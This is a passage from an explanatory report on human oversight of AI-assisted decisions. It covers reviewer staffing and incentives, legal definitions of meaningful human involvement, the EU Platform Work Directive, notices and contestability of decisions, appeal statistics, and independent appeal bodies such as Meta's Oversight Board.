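| 30 | 10,000 | 6.7 |

An agency that plans for half a post is therefore assuming, perhaps without noticing, that two minutes per claim is enough. It would be better to base the time allowed on how long experienced officers take to decide claims from the full evidence. If most need 15 minutes, an officer with two minutes can read the AI's summary but cannot check it.

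Reviewers need extra time to overrule the AI. In the earlier example, they overruled it 2,800 times, fixing 2,000 errors and creating 800. If correcting and recording each of these decisions takes another 20 minutes, the overrides add 933 hours, and the agency needs four reviewers instead of 3.3.

The number of refusals also varies from month to month. Four reviewers have 500 hours a month between them, so if 3,000 refusals arrive in one month, they have ten minutes for each, and less if they spend time on overrides. The agency should hold the refusals back until reviewers can check them properly, and meanwhile continue payments to claimants who already receive them.

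Officers could make better use of the same 5,000 hours by spending longer on difficult files. They could give 12,000 straightforward refusals five minutes each and the other 8,000 half an hour each. But if the AI decides which files are straightforward, it may include some of its own errors, which would then get only five minutes of review.

Sterz and colleagues describe a sorting method called conformal prediction. The software produces a set of possible answers that has at least a chosen probability of containing the right one. If the set has one answer, the software decides, and if it has several, a person chooses among them. For certain tasks, this has made people and software more accurate together. But the probability is an average over all cases. With 100,000 claims and a 99% guarantee, the right answer could be missing from about 1,000 sets. If any of those sets has only one answer,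 the software will decide the claim wrongly and no officer will see it.

If the agency can afford only one reviewer, that person could examine 6,000 refusals properly or all 20,000 for four and a half minutes each. Checking a sample may reveal more about how the AI fails, but it leaves 14,000 people without a review. The EDPS adds that organisations usually check samples after the decisions have taken effect, when a claimant may already have lost money. The agency could instead use the AI for fewer decisions.

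### Targets and paperwork that discourage overrides

Reviewers can have the power, information and time to overrule the AI but little incentive to do so. Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and sent debt notices when the two did not match. Employees were responsible for checking the notices, but many approved them without a proper review. The EDPS blames internal policies and performance targets that prioritised the number of notices over their accuracy.

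Employers can influence reviewers without setting a target. The EDPS describes an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre on how 1,400 professionals used AI recommendations in hiring and lending. One AI was designed to reduce bias and another was not. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar conflict for a manager who must hire the best candidates and check that the hiring software is fair. The benefits agency could reduce this conflict by keeping its reviewers separate from staff who have to cut spending.

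Paperwork puts a less obvious pressure on reviewers to agree with the AI. Suppose an officer works seven hours a day and has a quota of 28 files, or 15 minutes each. Approving a refusal takes one click, while overriding it requires a 20-minute report. An officer who finds five errors spends 100 minutes on reports and finishes about seven files short. The manager sees a missed quota, even though the officer may be the best reviewer in the office.

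Requiring reasons also has benefits. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who expect to explain themselves may pay closer attention, but may also leave a wrong output alone because they doubt they can justify changing it. The agency needs some record of why officers override the AI, to find faults and notice discrimination. It could ask officers for a one-sentence reason for every override and for a random sample of approvals. It should also allow time for this in the quota, and judge officers by their accuracy on test files rather than by how many cases they clear.

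Officers may also be afraid to override a refusal because the mistake would be theirs alone if the AI was right, whereas they can point to the AI if they approve a wrong refusal. The EDPS argues that reviewers can use their authority only if they do not expect to be punished for it. Managers could reassure them by publicly supporting reasonable overrides that turn out to be mistaken.

### Blame for a reviewer who had no control

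Officers may have to answer for errors they could not prevent, a situation Elish calls the "moral crumple zone". Gaube and colleagues attribute this risk to poorly designed oversight.

The four conditions help in judging whether blame is fair. Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three (power, knowledge and self-control) are also the conditions for moral responsibility. An officer who had 20 seconds and no bank records lacked the knowledge to recognise a wrong refusal, so responsibility lies with whoever designed the job. An officer who had the evidence and plenty of time but approved the file unread deserves some blame. The agency can share responsibility if it knew officers were doing this, since it could have stopped them.

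A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 shows how hard it can be to assign blame when human oversight fails. One of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian while the safety driver was reportedly watching a television show on a phone. Investigators found that the distraction kept the driver from reacting in time, and that Uber had not done enough to make sure its drivers paid attention. Prosecutors charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and did not charge Uber. The driver made a bad choice, but Uber had designed a job that required someone to watch a car drive itself for hours and then react within seconds.

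Reviewers may feel less involved when they have no real choice. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt they knew less and saw a weaker link between their actions and the crash. The experiment measured how participants felt, so it isn't evidence of how people perform at work. But if an agency leaves its officers nothing to decide, they may stop seeing errors as theirs to prevent.

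Adding a second reviewer can make it even less clear who is responsible. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system, they found a risk that two people with formal oversight roles would each leave problems to the other. Writing down who does what, and when each person must step in, makes this risk easier to spot.

After a serious error, the agency should record what the officer could see, how many files the officer had that day and whether the override worked. The EDPS recommends investigating causes in this way because blaming one person can keep others from learning about the same hazard. Blame also makes people less willing to report their mistakes.

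### What the law counts as human involvement

Several laws now define what a reviewer must be able to do, but for different purposes. Under European, British and Californian privacy rules, human involvement can exempt a decision from the restrictions on automated decisions, so operators have a reason to exaggerate their reviewers' role. The EU's AI Act and its rules on platform work instead require oversight.

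| Law | What it requires of human involvement | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | More than a token part in the decision | Since May 2018 |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | A system that people can oversee, and overseers with competence, training, authority and support | From 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and benefits |
| UK data protection law | "Meaningful human involvement" | Since February 2026 |
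| California's privacy regulations | Understanding, analysis and authority to change the decision | From 1 January 2027 |
| EU Platform Work Directive | Enough staff, with authority to override and protection from reprisals | States had to adopt national laws by 2 December 2026 |

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts solely automated decisions, with exceptions for some contracts, laws and cases of explicit consent. Courts have found that the restriction can apply even when a person is involved. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber staff had played little more than a symbolic part in closing several drivers' accounts over alleged fraud. Later that year, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The ruling partly addresses Binns and Veale's criticism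 that Article 22 covers only the last step of a decision.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to suitable people and support them. The two articles cover most of what Sterz and colleagues mean by power and knowledge. But they set no minimum time for a review, and they do not specifically protect reviewers whose managers think they override the AI too often.

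Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the GDPR's approach by letting organisations make most significant decisions by solely automated means if they provide safeguards, including the chance to obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records. A decision counts as solely automated if no human had meaningful involvement in it, and anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. Ministers can specify in regulations what does or does not count as meaningful, so the standard could become clearer or weaker.

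California's definition is the easiest to apply. The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. The rules cover larger businesses, not government agencies, but the benefits agency could use the definition as a test. An officer who reads only the AI's summary would fail the second requirement. The definition does not mention time or targets, but an officer with two minutes could hardly analyse a file that takes 15 minutes to read.

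The EDPS suggests that, as a precaution, operators whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations should treat the system as though it made the decisions by itself, and build their safeguards accordingly.

### The Platform Work Directive

The most detailed protection for reviewers comes from the European Union's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which covers delivery riders, taxi drivers and other people who find work through apps. It tells EU countries what their national laws must achieve. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas that suggests why such rules matter. Nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated their account at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of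 wrongdoing.

Article 10 requires platforms to employ enough people to oversee the effects of automated decisions. These people must have the competence, training and authority to do the job, including the authority to override automated decisions. Platforms may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise mistreat them for doing it. A human must make any decision that restricts, suspends or closes a worker's account or does equivalent harm.

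At least every two years, platforms must also evaluate how their systems' decisions affect workers, with the involvement of workers' representatives. If they find a high risk of discrimination or a breach of someone's rights, they must take steps to prevent it from happening again, which can mean changing the system or no longer using it.

Article 11 requires a platform to give written reasons for suspending a worker's account, refusing payment or making a similarly serious decision, no later than the day the decision takes effect. The platform must also provide a contact person with the authority to discuss the decision. The worker can ask for a review and must receive a specific written reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks of making it, or pay adequate compensation if correction is impossible.

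Under these two deadlines, a platform can be required to correct a decision before it has to answer the request for review. If it wrongly suspends a rider on 1 March and the rider asks for a review on 8 March, the correction is due by 15 March but the reply is not due until 22 March. National laws may be more generous to workers than the directive, so a country could require the reply to arrive before the correction is due.

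Platforms also may not punish workers for complaining. If workers believe a platform dismissed them for using their rights, it must give them written grounds for the dismissal. If they can show facts that suggest this, the platform generally has to prove that it had another reason. The directive does not extend this rule on proof to reviewers, who may find it hard to show that a manager dismissed them for overruling the AI. Data protection authorities can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules on automated management.

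The European Union's directive does not specify how many reviewers are "sufficient" or require a different person to carry out the review that a worker requests. A country could copy the directive's wording and still allow one employee to approve hundreds of suspensions a day. National regulators could prevent this by asking platforms for the same staffing calculation as the benefits agency's, showing the number of decisions, the minutes spent on each and the hours available.

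### Which countries met the deadline

Only four EU countries put the directive into national law by the deadline of 2 December 2026, according to Stawiska (2026) in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*. Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, lists them as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. About ten others had finished consultations or published plans. Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had adopted parts of the directive, while Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status.

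Simet and Bacciarelli counted only three countries on 1 December, probably because Lithuania acted so late. The Lithuanian news agency ELTA reported parliament's approval that same day in *Seimas pritarė siūlymams, kaip gerinti darbo platformose sąlygas*. The changes start in January, according to the headline of 15min's *Nuo sausio*, so Lithuanian workers may have to wait a little longer to use them.

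Some large countries were much further behind. France's labour minister had said France would miss the deadline, and eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft law. The Bundesrat, which represents Germany's states, had called on the federal government to produce a draft law (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026, *Employees without Employers*). The Bundesrat also wanted food delivery platforms to employ their riders directly. The directive requires countries to give people who work through subcontractors the same protection, but a rider may still struggle to find out which company made a decision.

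The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) reports that, on the day of the deadline, the European Commission urged governments to adopt the rules "swiftly, fully and effectively". The Court of Justice can fine countries that are late. In 2025 it fined Germany €34 million for its delay in adopting a whistleblower protection directive.

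Workers generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company until their country passes a law to implement it. Until then, they have to rely on older rules, which can still be costly for a platform. Simet and Bacciarelli report that Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for using automated systems to dismiss drivers.

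## Tell people about the decision and let them challenge it

Even a reviewer with enough time and authority can miss a fact that only the claimant knows. To supply that fact, the claimant must find out about the decision, learn the reasons for it, judge whether it is wrong, choose where to complain, gather evidence and respond to the answer to the complaint. People can give up at any of these steps, and the operator's design choices affect how many do.

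### A notice people can use

People have little reason to question a figure if they don't know that software produced it. From 2 December 2027, Article 26 of the AI Act will require organisations to tell people when a high-risk system is used to make, or help make, decisions about them. But a refused claimant would learn very little from a sentence like "we use AI". The table shows a fuller notice that the invented benefits agency could send to a claimant whose back payment the software counted as monthly income.

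| What the notice covers | What the agency might write |
|---|---|
| The decision | We have refused your claim from 1 June. |
| The AI's part | Software worked out your income and recommended a refusal. An officer approved it without seeing your payslips. |
| The data | Income in May: £3,000, from your bank account. |
| The reasons | The limit is £1,400 a month, and we counted £3,000 as your monthly income. |
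| The deadline | Tell us by 15 July if you disagree. |
| The route | Call this number, return the form below or visit any office. You do not need to give legal reasons. |
| The help | This independent adviser is free and can ask for your file. We can provide an interpreter. |

The line about data may be the most useful. Huang and Grote (2026) argue in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that the easiest way to find a mistake in someone's record is to ask that person to check it. The line about the AI's part matters because a claimant needs to know what both the official and the software did. An official may misuse a good recommendation or make up for a bad one.

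A long notice can be as hard to use as a vague one. A non-binding blueprint from the Biden White House called for brief, clear notices about people's right to a human alternative, and for research on whether people could use those notices. The agency could show its letter to 20 claimants and ask them which income figure the agency used and what they would do if it was wrong. The route for challenging a decision also has to work for people who struggle with technology. Colorado once required people claiming unemployment benefits to verify their identity with a smartphone, and many could not get paid because no human alternative was readily available.

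The best time to send a notice is before the decision takes effect. At least 24 American states require election officials to let voters fix a problem with the signature on a postal ballot, including when signature-matching software has wrongly flagged it. Officials contact the voter, who can send a new signature or other proof. The benefits agency could likewise send claimants the income figure before refusing them and give them two weeks to correct it.

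### Explanation and justification

Once people know about a decision, they need to know why it went against them. Diakopoulos distinguishes an explanation, which describes how a system reached its result, from a justification, which gives reasons for thinking the result acceptable. A justification might appeal to a law, a company policy or an ethical principle.

In one of Huang and Grote's examples, a bank refuses a mortgage to Aisha, a first-time buyer. The bank's explanation might be that repayments on her existing debts take up 50% of her income, above its limit of 40% (these figures are invented for illustration). Its justification is that the limit is part of its responsible lending policy and protects people from loans they can't afford. Aisha can dispute the explanation by showing that the bank has her debts wrong. If the figures are right, she can still dispute the justification,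 for example by arguing that fair lending rules should override such a narrow test.

Operators often give people only an explanation of how the system works. For *Two Means to an End Goal*, Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 experts on the regulation and design of AI. One pointed out that such an explanation does not show that the system's decision is correct or legitimate. The benefits agency's notice should therefore name the rule that sets the income limit and tell claimants where to read it.

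An explanation achieves little if nobody will act on it. The White House blueprint describes a patient who could not get pain medication because a hospital's software had confused her records with her dog's. Even after she tracked down the explanation, her doctors were afraid to override the system.

### Recourse and contestation

Many systems give a counterfactual explanation for a refusal, which describes a change that would have led to a different result. The bank might tell Aisha that it would have approved her mortgage if she had earned £750 more a month. This helps with recourse, which means changing something to get a better result next time. But it may be useless for contestation, which means arguing that the present result is wrong.

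Suppose Aisha earns £3,000 a month and pays £900 towards her debts, or 30% of her income. The bank's records still include a £600-a-month car loan that she has paid off, so it calculates £1,500, or 50%. The bank tells her that she would qualify for a mortgage if she earned another £750 a month. This accurately describes its model, because the extra income would bring the ratio down to 40%. But if Aisha trusts the explanation, she may take a second job to get a mortgage she already qualifies for. If the bank had told her that she needed a ratio of 40% or less, she could have worked out her own ratio and noticed the mistake. A list of the debts it had counted would have been even better.

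Many counterfactuals are true at once, and the bank can choose which to give. Huang and Grote warn that a decision-maker may pick the ones that suit it, which is known as explanation hacking. Recourse and contestation also tend to require different counterfactuals. People seeking recourse need to hear about things they can change, such as their savings, while people contesting a decision may need to know whether it depended on something they cannot change, such as their race.

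Testing for this can take many questions. A hiring model might reject a Black woman and still reject her if only her race or only her gender were different, but accept her if both were. With three yes-or-no characteristics, there are seven combinations of changes to test, and with ten there are 1,023.

Huang and Grote propose letting people ask the model a limited number of their own questions, with help from a caseworker who understands the system and the law. A claimant at the benefits agency could ask what the result would be if May's income were £900. The limit is necessary because repeated questions can reveal private data or let someone reconstruct the model. Huang and Grote have not tried this, and they acknowledge that caseworkers are expensive and that privileged people may be better at gaming a model they understand. A good notice is a cheaper way to deal with simple mistakes in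 the data.

### Evidence to start a review and evidence to overturn a decision

Huang and Grote also separate the evidence needed to start a review from the evidence needed to overturn a decision. To start a review, a person only has to show a serious possibility of error. A claimant who writes that "the £3,000 was back pay" has done that. To overturn the refusal, the agency may need a payslip showing which months the money covers. If it demands the payslip before starting the review, it will turn away people whose former employers are slow to reply. It should start the review based on the claimant's letter, then help to find the payslip.

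Operators sometimes ask for evidence they don't need. The US health department's inspector general examined denials by insurers in Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the government-run health insurance that mainly covers older Americans. The resulting report, *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*, found that insurers said some treatment requests lacked documents when the patients' existing medical records were sufficient.

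*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) argues that common technical explanations can justify starting a review but not overturning a decision. For example, a tool might show that asking for a larger loan would improve Aisha's chances. This odd result would suggest that the model is wrong about some people like her, but it could still be right about Aisha. The paper identifies three kinds of evidence that can justify overturning a decision.

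- Incorrect data, if correcting it would change the result. Aisha's car loan is an example.
- Relevant evidence that the system did not consider. A student accused of cheating might produce handwritten notes and earlier drafts.
- Conflicting predictions from equally good models.

Conflicting predictions arise because developers make many arbitrary choices when they train a model. Different choices could have produced models that are just as accurate overall but disagree about particular people. If 70 out of 100 such models would refuse Aisha and 30 would approve her, at least 30 of them are wrong about her, whichever answer is correct. This is a good reason to review her case but a weaker reason to overturn the refusal, because the 30 models that would approve her may be the wrong ones.

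Freiesleben and colleagues ask only whether a decision meets the operator's own standards, so they set aside claims that those standards are unfair. Huang and Grote consider such claims. They think an applicant could contest a rejection on the basis of evidence that they would have got an interview if they were white, and that this evidence could be enough on its own.

Training extra models and answering people's questions would cost money and might expose trade secrets. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that without this information, the right to contest a decision could be meaningless. They add that an operator who can't support challenges should perhaps not automate the decision.

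### Where to complain and what the law provides

A claimant may not know whether to complain to the agency, a regulator, an ombudsman or a court. The agency can help by naming one place to start and forwarding complaints that arrive at the wrong office. Courts can force an operator to act, but few people can afford to sue over a month's benefits.

The AI Act includes two rights that people could easily mistake for a right of appeal. Under Article 85, any person or organisation with grounds to think that someone has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces it. They do not have to be personally affected. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the article does not entitle anyone to a new decision.

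Article 86 gives people the right to an explanation of decisions based on the output of most kinds of high-risk AI system, including those used for benefits, hiring and credit. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and they must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then obtain from the operator a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies even if an official made the final decision, but it does not entitle the person to a different result.

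Article 22 of the GDPR goes further, but generally covers only fully automated decisions. It lets people obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues think the right to express a point of view should let people submit new evidence. They also quote the law professors Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban, who found the right to contest "barely articulated" in the regulation.

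In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), Kaminski and Urban argued that the United States needs its own individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process, the American legal tradition of fair procedure. This right would add to earlier American proposals, which had concentrated on supervising whole systems, often before anyone used them.

They distinguish precise rules from flexible standards, and rights to a procedure from rights to a particular outcome. A rule that the benefits agency must answer within 14 days is easy to enforce, while a duty to respond fairly suits unusual cases better but leaves more room for argument about what is fair. Both are procedural rights, and they help a claimant little unless the law also says that a back payment does not count as monthly income.

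Operators can also obstruct a challenge without formally rejecting it. Diakopoulos cites research on dozens of real disputes over AI in which operators denied responsibility, played down the harm, blamed their staff, withheld information or delayed. To guard against this, the agency should set a deadline for its reply and name the person handling the case. The reply should address the claimant's argument. If the claimant says the money was back pay, for example, the agency should not just repeat the income limit. The reply should also list the evidence the agency considered and explain where the claimant can go next.

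### How many people appeal

A right to challenge decisions helps only the people who use it. American health insurers publish unusually detailed figures on appeals, but do not separate decisions that involved AI from those that didn't.

Insurers often require doctors to get approval, called prior authorization, before giving a treatment. KFF, a health policy research organisation, reports in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) that Medicare Advantage insurers wholly or partly denied 4.1 million of these requests in 2024. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and 80.7% of the appeals succeeded at least in part.

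Appeals are much rarer in plans bought through the Affordable Care Act marketplaces. The 2024 figures cover claims for payment after treatment. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) reports about 85 million denied claims for care within insurers' networks and at least 262,982 appeals. It gives the failure rate for appeals as 66%, though its own counts work out at 63%.

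KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gives the newest figures, for 2025, on requests for approval before treatment. But insurers did not have to publish how many appeals they received.

| Plans and decisions | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, before treatment, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Medicare Advantage, before treatment, largest insurers, 2025 | Not published | 67% |
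| Marketplace, after treatment, 2024 | About 0.3% | 34–37% |
| Marketplace, before treatment, largest insurers, 2025 | Not published | 43% |

The 2025 figure covers only the six largest insurers and leaves out urgent requests, so the difference between 80.7% and 67% does not show that Medicare Advantage appeals became harder to win. Success rates also varied widely by insurer, from 40% of appeals at Kaiser Permanente to more than 90% at Centene.

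One reason for the low numbers is that many people don't know they can appeal. In a 2023 KFF survey, only 40% of consumers believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert. The share was 58% among people with Medicare and 34% among people with marketplace plans.

The type of decision matters too. Only 5% of the reasons marketplace insurers gave for denials concerned medical necessity, while 25% were administrative, such as a duplicate claim or missing information. A doctor's office may respond by sending a new claim, and the original still counts as denied even if the insurer pays the new one. The 85 million denials may therefore include treatments that insurers later paid for.

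### What appeals show about everyone else

About four-fifths of Medicare Advantage appeals succeeded in 2024, but that rate may not hold for the 88.5% of denials that nobody appealed. Successful appeals made up 9.3% of all denials, and failed appeals 2.2%. If every denial had gone to appeal, the share overturned could have been anywhere from about 9% to 98%.

People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, which would make the success rate higher than the overall error rate. Other people with strong cases may be too ill or busy to appeal. An appeal can also succeed because the doctor adds a document missing from the original request, in which case the insurer may not have made a mistake.

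The benefits agency would face the same uncertainty. Suppose it receives 1,200 appeals against its 20,000 refusals and correctly overturns 400. It might have wrongly refused 4,000 people, a tenth of whom appealed, or 2,000 people, a fifth of whom appealed. The appeal figures would be the same either way, but 3,600 people would still be without money they were owed in the first case, and 1,600 in the second.

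To tell these cases apart, the agency has to check refusals that nobody appealed. If it checked a random sample of 500 refusals and found that 20% were wrong, the true share would probably be between 16.5% and 23.5%. HHS OIG did a similar check on a random sample of 250 prior authorization denials that 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers had issued in one week of June 2019. Its reviewers found that 13% met Medicare's coverage rules. Advisory Board (2022) reports that insurers reversed only about 3% of the denials.

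That 13% is far below the success rate of appeals, though the figures come from different years and appeals can include new evidence. But if the same share held in 2024, about 530,000 of the requests denied that year would have met the rules.

### Reviews that start automatically

An operator can spare people some of the effort of appealing by starting a review itself. In Medicare Advantage, if an insurer rejects a patient's appeal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. Patients with marketplace plans have to request an outside review. Among insurers with enough cases to report, patients requested one for only 4% of the appeals they had lost, although some claims do not qualify for outside review.

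Automatic review may also improve the earlier decision. KFF reports that the inspector general has suggested Medicare Advantage insurers may consider appeals more carefully because they know an outsider will check any they reject. This could help explain why more appeals succeed in Medicare Advantage than in marketplace plans, but the plans also differ in their patients and the treatments they cover.

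The automatic step in Medicare Advantage still depends on someone making the first appeal. The benefits agency could help people who never appeal by automatically reviewing the most serious refusals a second time. If 3,000 of its 20,000 refusals stop an existing payment, reviewing each of those for 15 minutes would take 750 hours, or half a full-time post. The review should include a call to the claimant, because a second officer with the same file may make the same mistake as the first.

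Some of the experts interviewed by Schmude and colleagues worried that making challenges easier would bring too many. One predicted that institutions that did it properly would be "submerged by requests and contestation". If half of the agency's refused claimants appealed and each appeal took an hour, the agency would need between six and seven full-time reviewers. Judging by the insurance figures, that many appeals are unlikely, at least while appealing takes effort. The agency should still expect a lot of complaints if a fifth of its refusals are wrong, but it could prevent many appeals by letting claimants correct their data before it refuses their claims.

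### Complaining as a group

Some faults are hard for one person to challenge. Suppose the error with back payments costs 600 claimants £150 each. Few of them will spend several days trying to recover £150. If 60 do, the agency may correct 60 files without noticing that the software caused all the errors. A welfare rights group that saw several of the letters could spot the common cause and ask the agency to check every claim with a back payment.

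Diakopoulos notes that unions, professional bodies and public-interest organisations often have more money and information than individuals, and can keep up pressure for longer. Operators can help people with the same problem find each other. The benefits agency could print an advice group's phone number on every refusal letter, and accept a single complaint on behalf of many claimants.

Groups can also challenge the policy behind a system. Schmude and colleagues asked their experts to take the point of view of a claimant flagged by an algorithm that France's family benefits agency used to detect fraud. A claimant who wins an individual challenge may clear their name while the algorithm keeps flagging other people in the same way. The experts thought collective action was better suited to challenging such patterns, but that EU law had not developed it enough.

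EU law lets approved consumer organisations take a business to court on behalf of consumers when it breaks the AI Act. This could help bank customers like Aisha, but it is less likely to help benefits claimants, because a public agency is not usually a business selling to consumers. An organisation supporting claimants could still complain to the regulator under Article 85, or use whatever collective procedures national law provides.

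A group complaint can take months, which is too long for a claimant whose rent is due on Friday. The group's leaders might also accept a solution that works for most members but not for someone with unusual circumstances. The agency should therefore keep deciding individual challenges while it investigates the group's complaint. It should also extend the deadline for individual appeals for claimants who prefer to wait for the result of the group's complaint.

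## Choose who hears appeals and keep them independent

A claimant can file a good appeal on time and still lose because the person who hears it has a reason to defend the original decision. The operator has to decide who hears appeals, who appoints and pays them, which records they can see, and whether it must follow their rulings. Appeal bodies with more independence tend to be slower and more expensive, so most operators need more than one body.

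### Seven kinds of appeal body

The table shows how each kind of body usually works, although laws and budgets vary between countries.

| Body | Independence | Access to records | Power over the decision | Speed and cost | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second employee | Low, with the same manager and targets | Full | Can change it if managers allow | Days, cheap | High |
| Separate internal unit | Moderate | Full | Usually final within the organisation | Weeks, fairly cheap | High |
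| Industry-funded board | Depends on who appoints and pays | Whatever the company supplies | Whatever the company has agreed to obey | Months, expensive per case | Very low |
| Certified outside body | Fairly high | Whatever the two sides send | Often advisory | Weeks or months, a fee per case | Moderate |
| Ombudsman | High | Usually a legal right to demand them | Usually recommends a remedy | Months, free to the complainant | Limited by budget |
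| Regulator | High, though ministers may control its budget | Legal powers to investigate | Can fine or give orders, but may not reopen one person's case | Months or years, free to the complainant | Low for individual cases |
| Court | Highest | Can order disclosure | Binding | Months or years, often expensive | Low |

At the invented benefits agency, a second officer could correct a misread payslip the same afternoon. But that officer has the same manager and targets as the first and may have seen the same AI recommendation. A separate appeals unit with its own head and budget avoids some of these pressures. It still answers to the agency's chief executive, who may not welcome the cost of paying more claims.

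An ombudsman investigates complaints that an organisation has treated someone badly, which suits AI errors that come from a faulty process. But an ombudsman who has to wait for complaints will miss faults that nobody reports. According to Local Government Lawyer, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found that ombudsmen could identify systemic failings better if they could start investigations themselves. The public services ombudsmen in Wales and Northern Ireland can do this, but England's local government ombudsman and the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman cannot.

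An operator can combine a fast internal review with a slower independent one. Britain's benefits system, for example, requires most claimants to ask the Department for Work and Pensions to reconsider before they appeal to a tribunal. But people drop out between the stages. Of the invented agency's 1,200 appeals, 400 are justified. Suppose its internal unit allows 250 of those and rejects the other 950 appeals, including 150 justified ones. Suppose also that an outside body catches 90% of the errors in the cases it reviews. If a third of the rejected claimants go on to that body, including 50 of the 150 with justified appeals, it corrects 45 refusals. If all 950 cases go there automatically, as they do in Medicare Advantage, it corrects 135. At £100 a case, automatic referral costs about £63,000 more, or £700 for each extra claimant who gets money they were owed.

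### What keeps an appeal body independent

An appeal body needs fixed terms and outside funding for the same reasons that a panel of affected people does. A single long term is safer than several short ones, because members who hope for reappointment may avoid rulings that annoy whoever reappoints them. The operator should not be able to remove a member because of a ruling, and the funder should set the budget several years ahead.

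The outside body that hears appeals should take cases directly from claimants. If the agency chose the cases, it could send the easy ones and hold back any that might expose a fault in the software. The body should also receive the same records the agency had, including the AI's output, the data it used and the officer's notes. If the agency doesn't send them by a deadline, the claimant should win by default, because otherwise the agency could win by withholding evidence.

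### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, created the best-known industry-funded board, the Oversight Board. AFP's *Zuckerberg* (2019) reported that the board's charter gave it authority to overrule chief executive Mark Zuckerberg on which posts stay up. The charter grew out of Zuckerberg's idea of a "supreme court" for difficult decisions about posts.

Meta chose the Board's four co-chairs, then worked with them to choose the other founding members. A committee of the Board now selects new members, and the trustees of a separate trust formally appoint them. Members can serve up to three terms of three years each. The trustees can remove a member for breaking the code of conduct but not for a ruling.

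The trust also pays for the Board. Meta put in $130 million in 2019 and announced another $150 million in 2022. Meta cannot take the money back, so it cannot cut off the Board's funding over rulings it dislikes. But the money will eventually run out, and Meta decides whether to provide more.

Users can appeal to the Board about a post on Facebook, Instagram or Threads once they have exhausted Meta's own appeals process, and Meta can also refer cases. The Board picks the few cases it will hear. A panel usually drafts the full decision, and a majority of the Board must approve it. The ruling on the post binds Meta unless carrying it out could break the law. The Board can also recommend changes to Meta's rules. Meta must respond publicly to these recommendations but does not have to adopt them.

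A single case can raise issues that affect many other people. In December 2026 the Oversight Board ruled on an AI-generated video of a Buddhist monk asking for support on a peace march. It let the video stay up and recommended several ways to help users recognise AI content that could be part of a scam (*Meta Must Bring in New Measures To Better Identify AI Scam Content*, 2026). The person who appealed lost, but the recommendations could protect other users if Meta accepts them.

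The Oversight Board (2024) says on its website that it has made more than 250 recommendations to Meta, of which 60% are complete or in progress. About 100 are neither. The 60% combines finished changes with promised ones, and a count of recommendations does not show how much each one helped users.

The Board decides very few of the cases people bring to it. It reported about 400,000 appeals in 2023 and published 53 decisions, or roughly one for every 7,500 appeals. It overturned Meta's original decision in about nine out of ten of those decisions, but this is weak evidence of Meta's overall error rate because the Board picks difficult and important cases.

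### Criticism of the Board and replies to it

Critics say the Board's remit is too narrow. It can order Meta to restore a post, but can only recommend that Meta change the rule or the software that removed it. In September 2026 the Board called Meta's rules on AI deepfakes "consistently and fundamentally inadequate" and asked Meta to prioritize AI content that users report (Bell, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes*). The Board could not strike the rules down, as a court often could, and had to wait for Meta's reply.

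The Board's supporters can answer that publicity puts some pressure on Meta. Meta has to explain publicly why it refuses a recommendation, and journalists and regulators can quote the Board's reasons. The Board can also reject a penalty that Meta's rules do not provide for. In 2021 it upheld the suspension of Donald Trump's accounts but found that Meta was wrong to make it indefinite. Meta then limited the suspension to two years.

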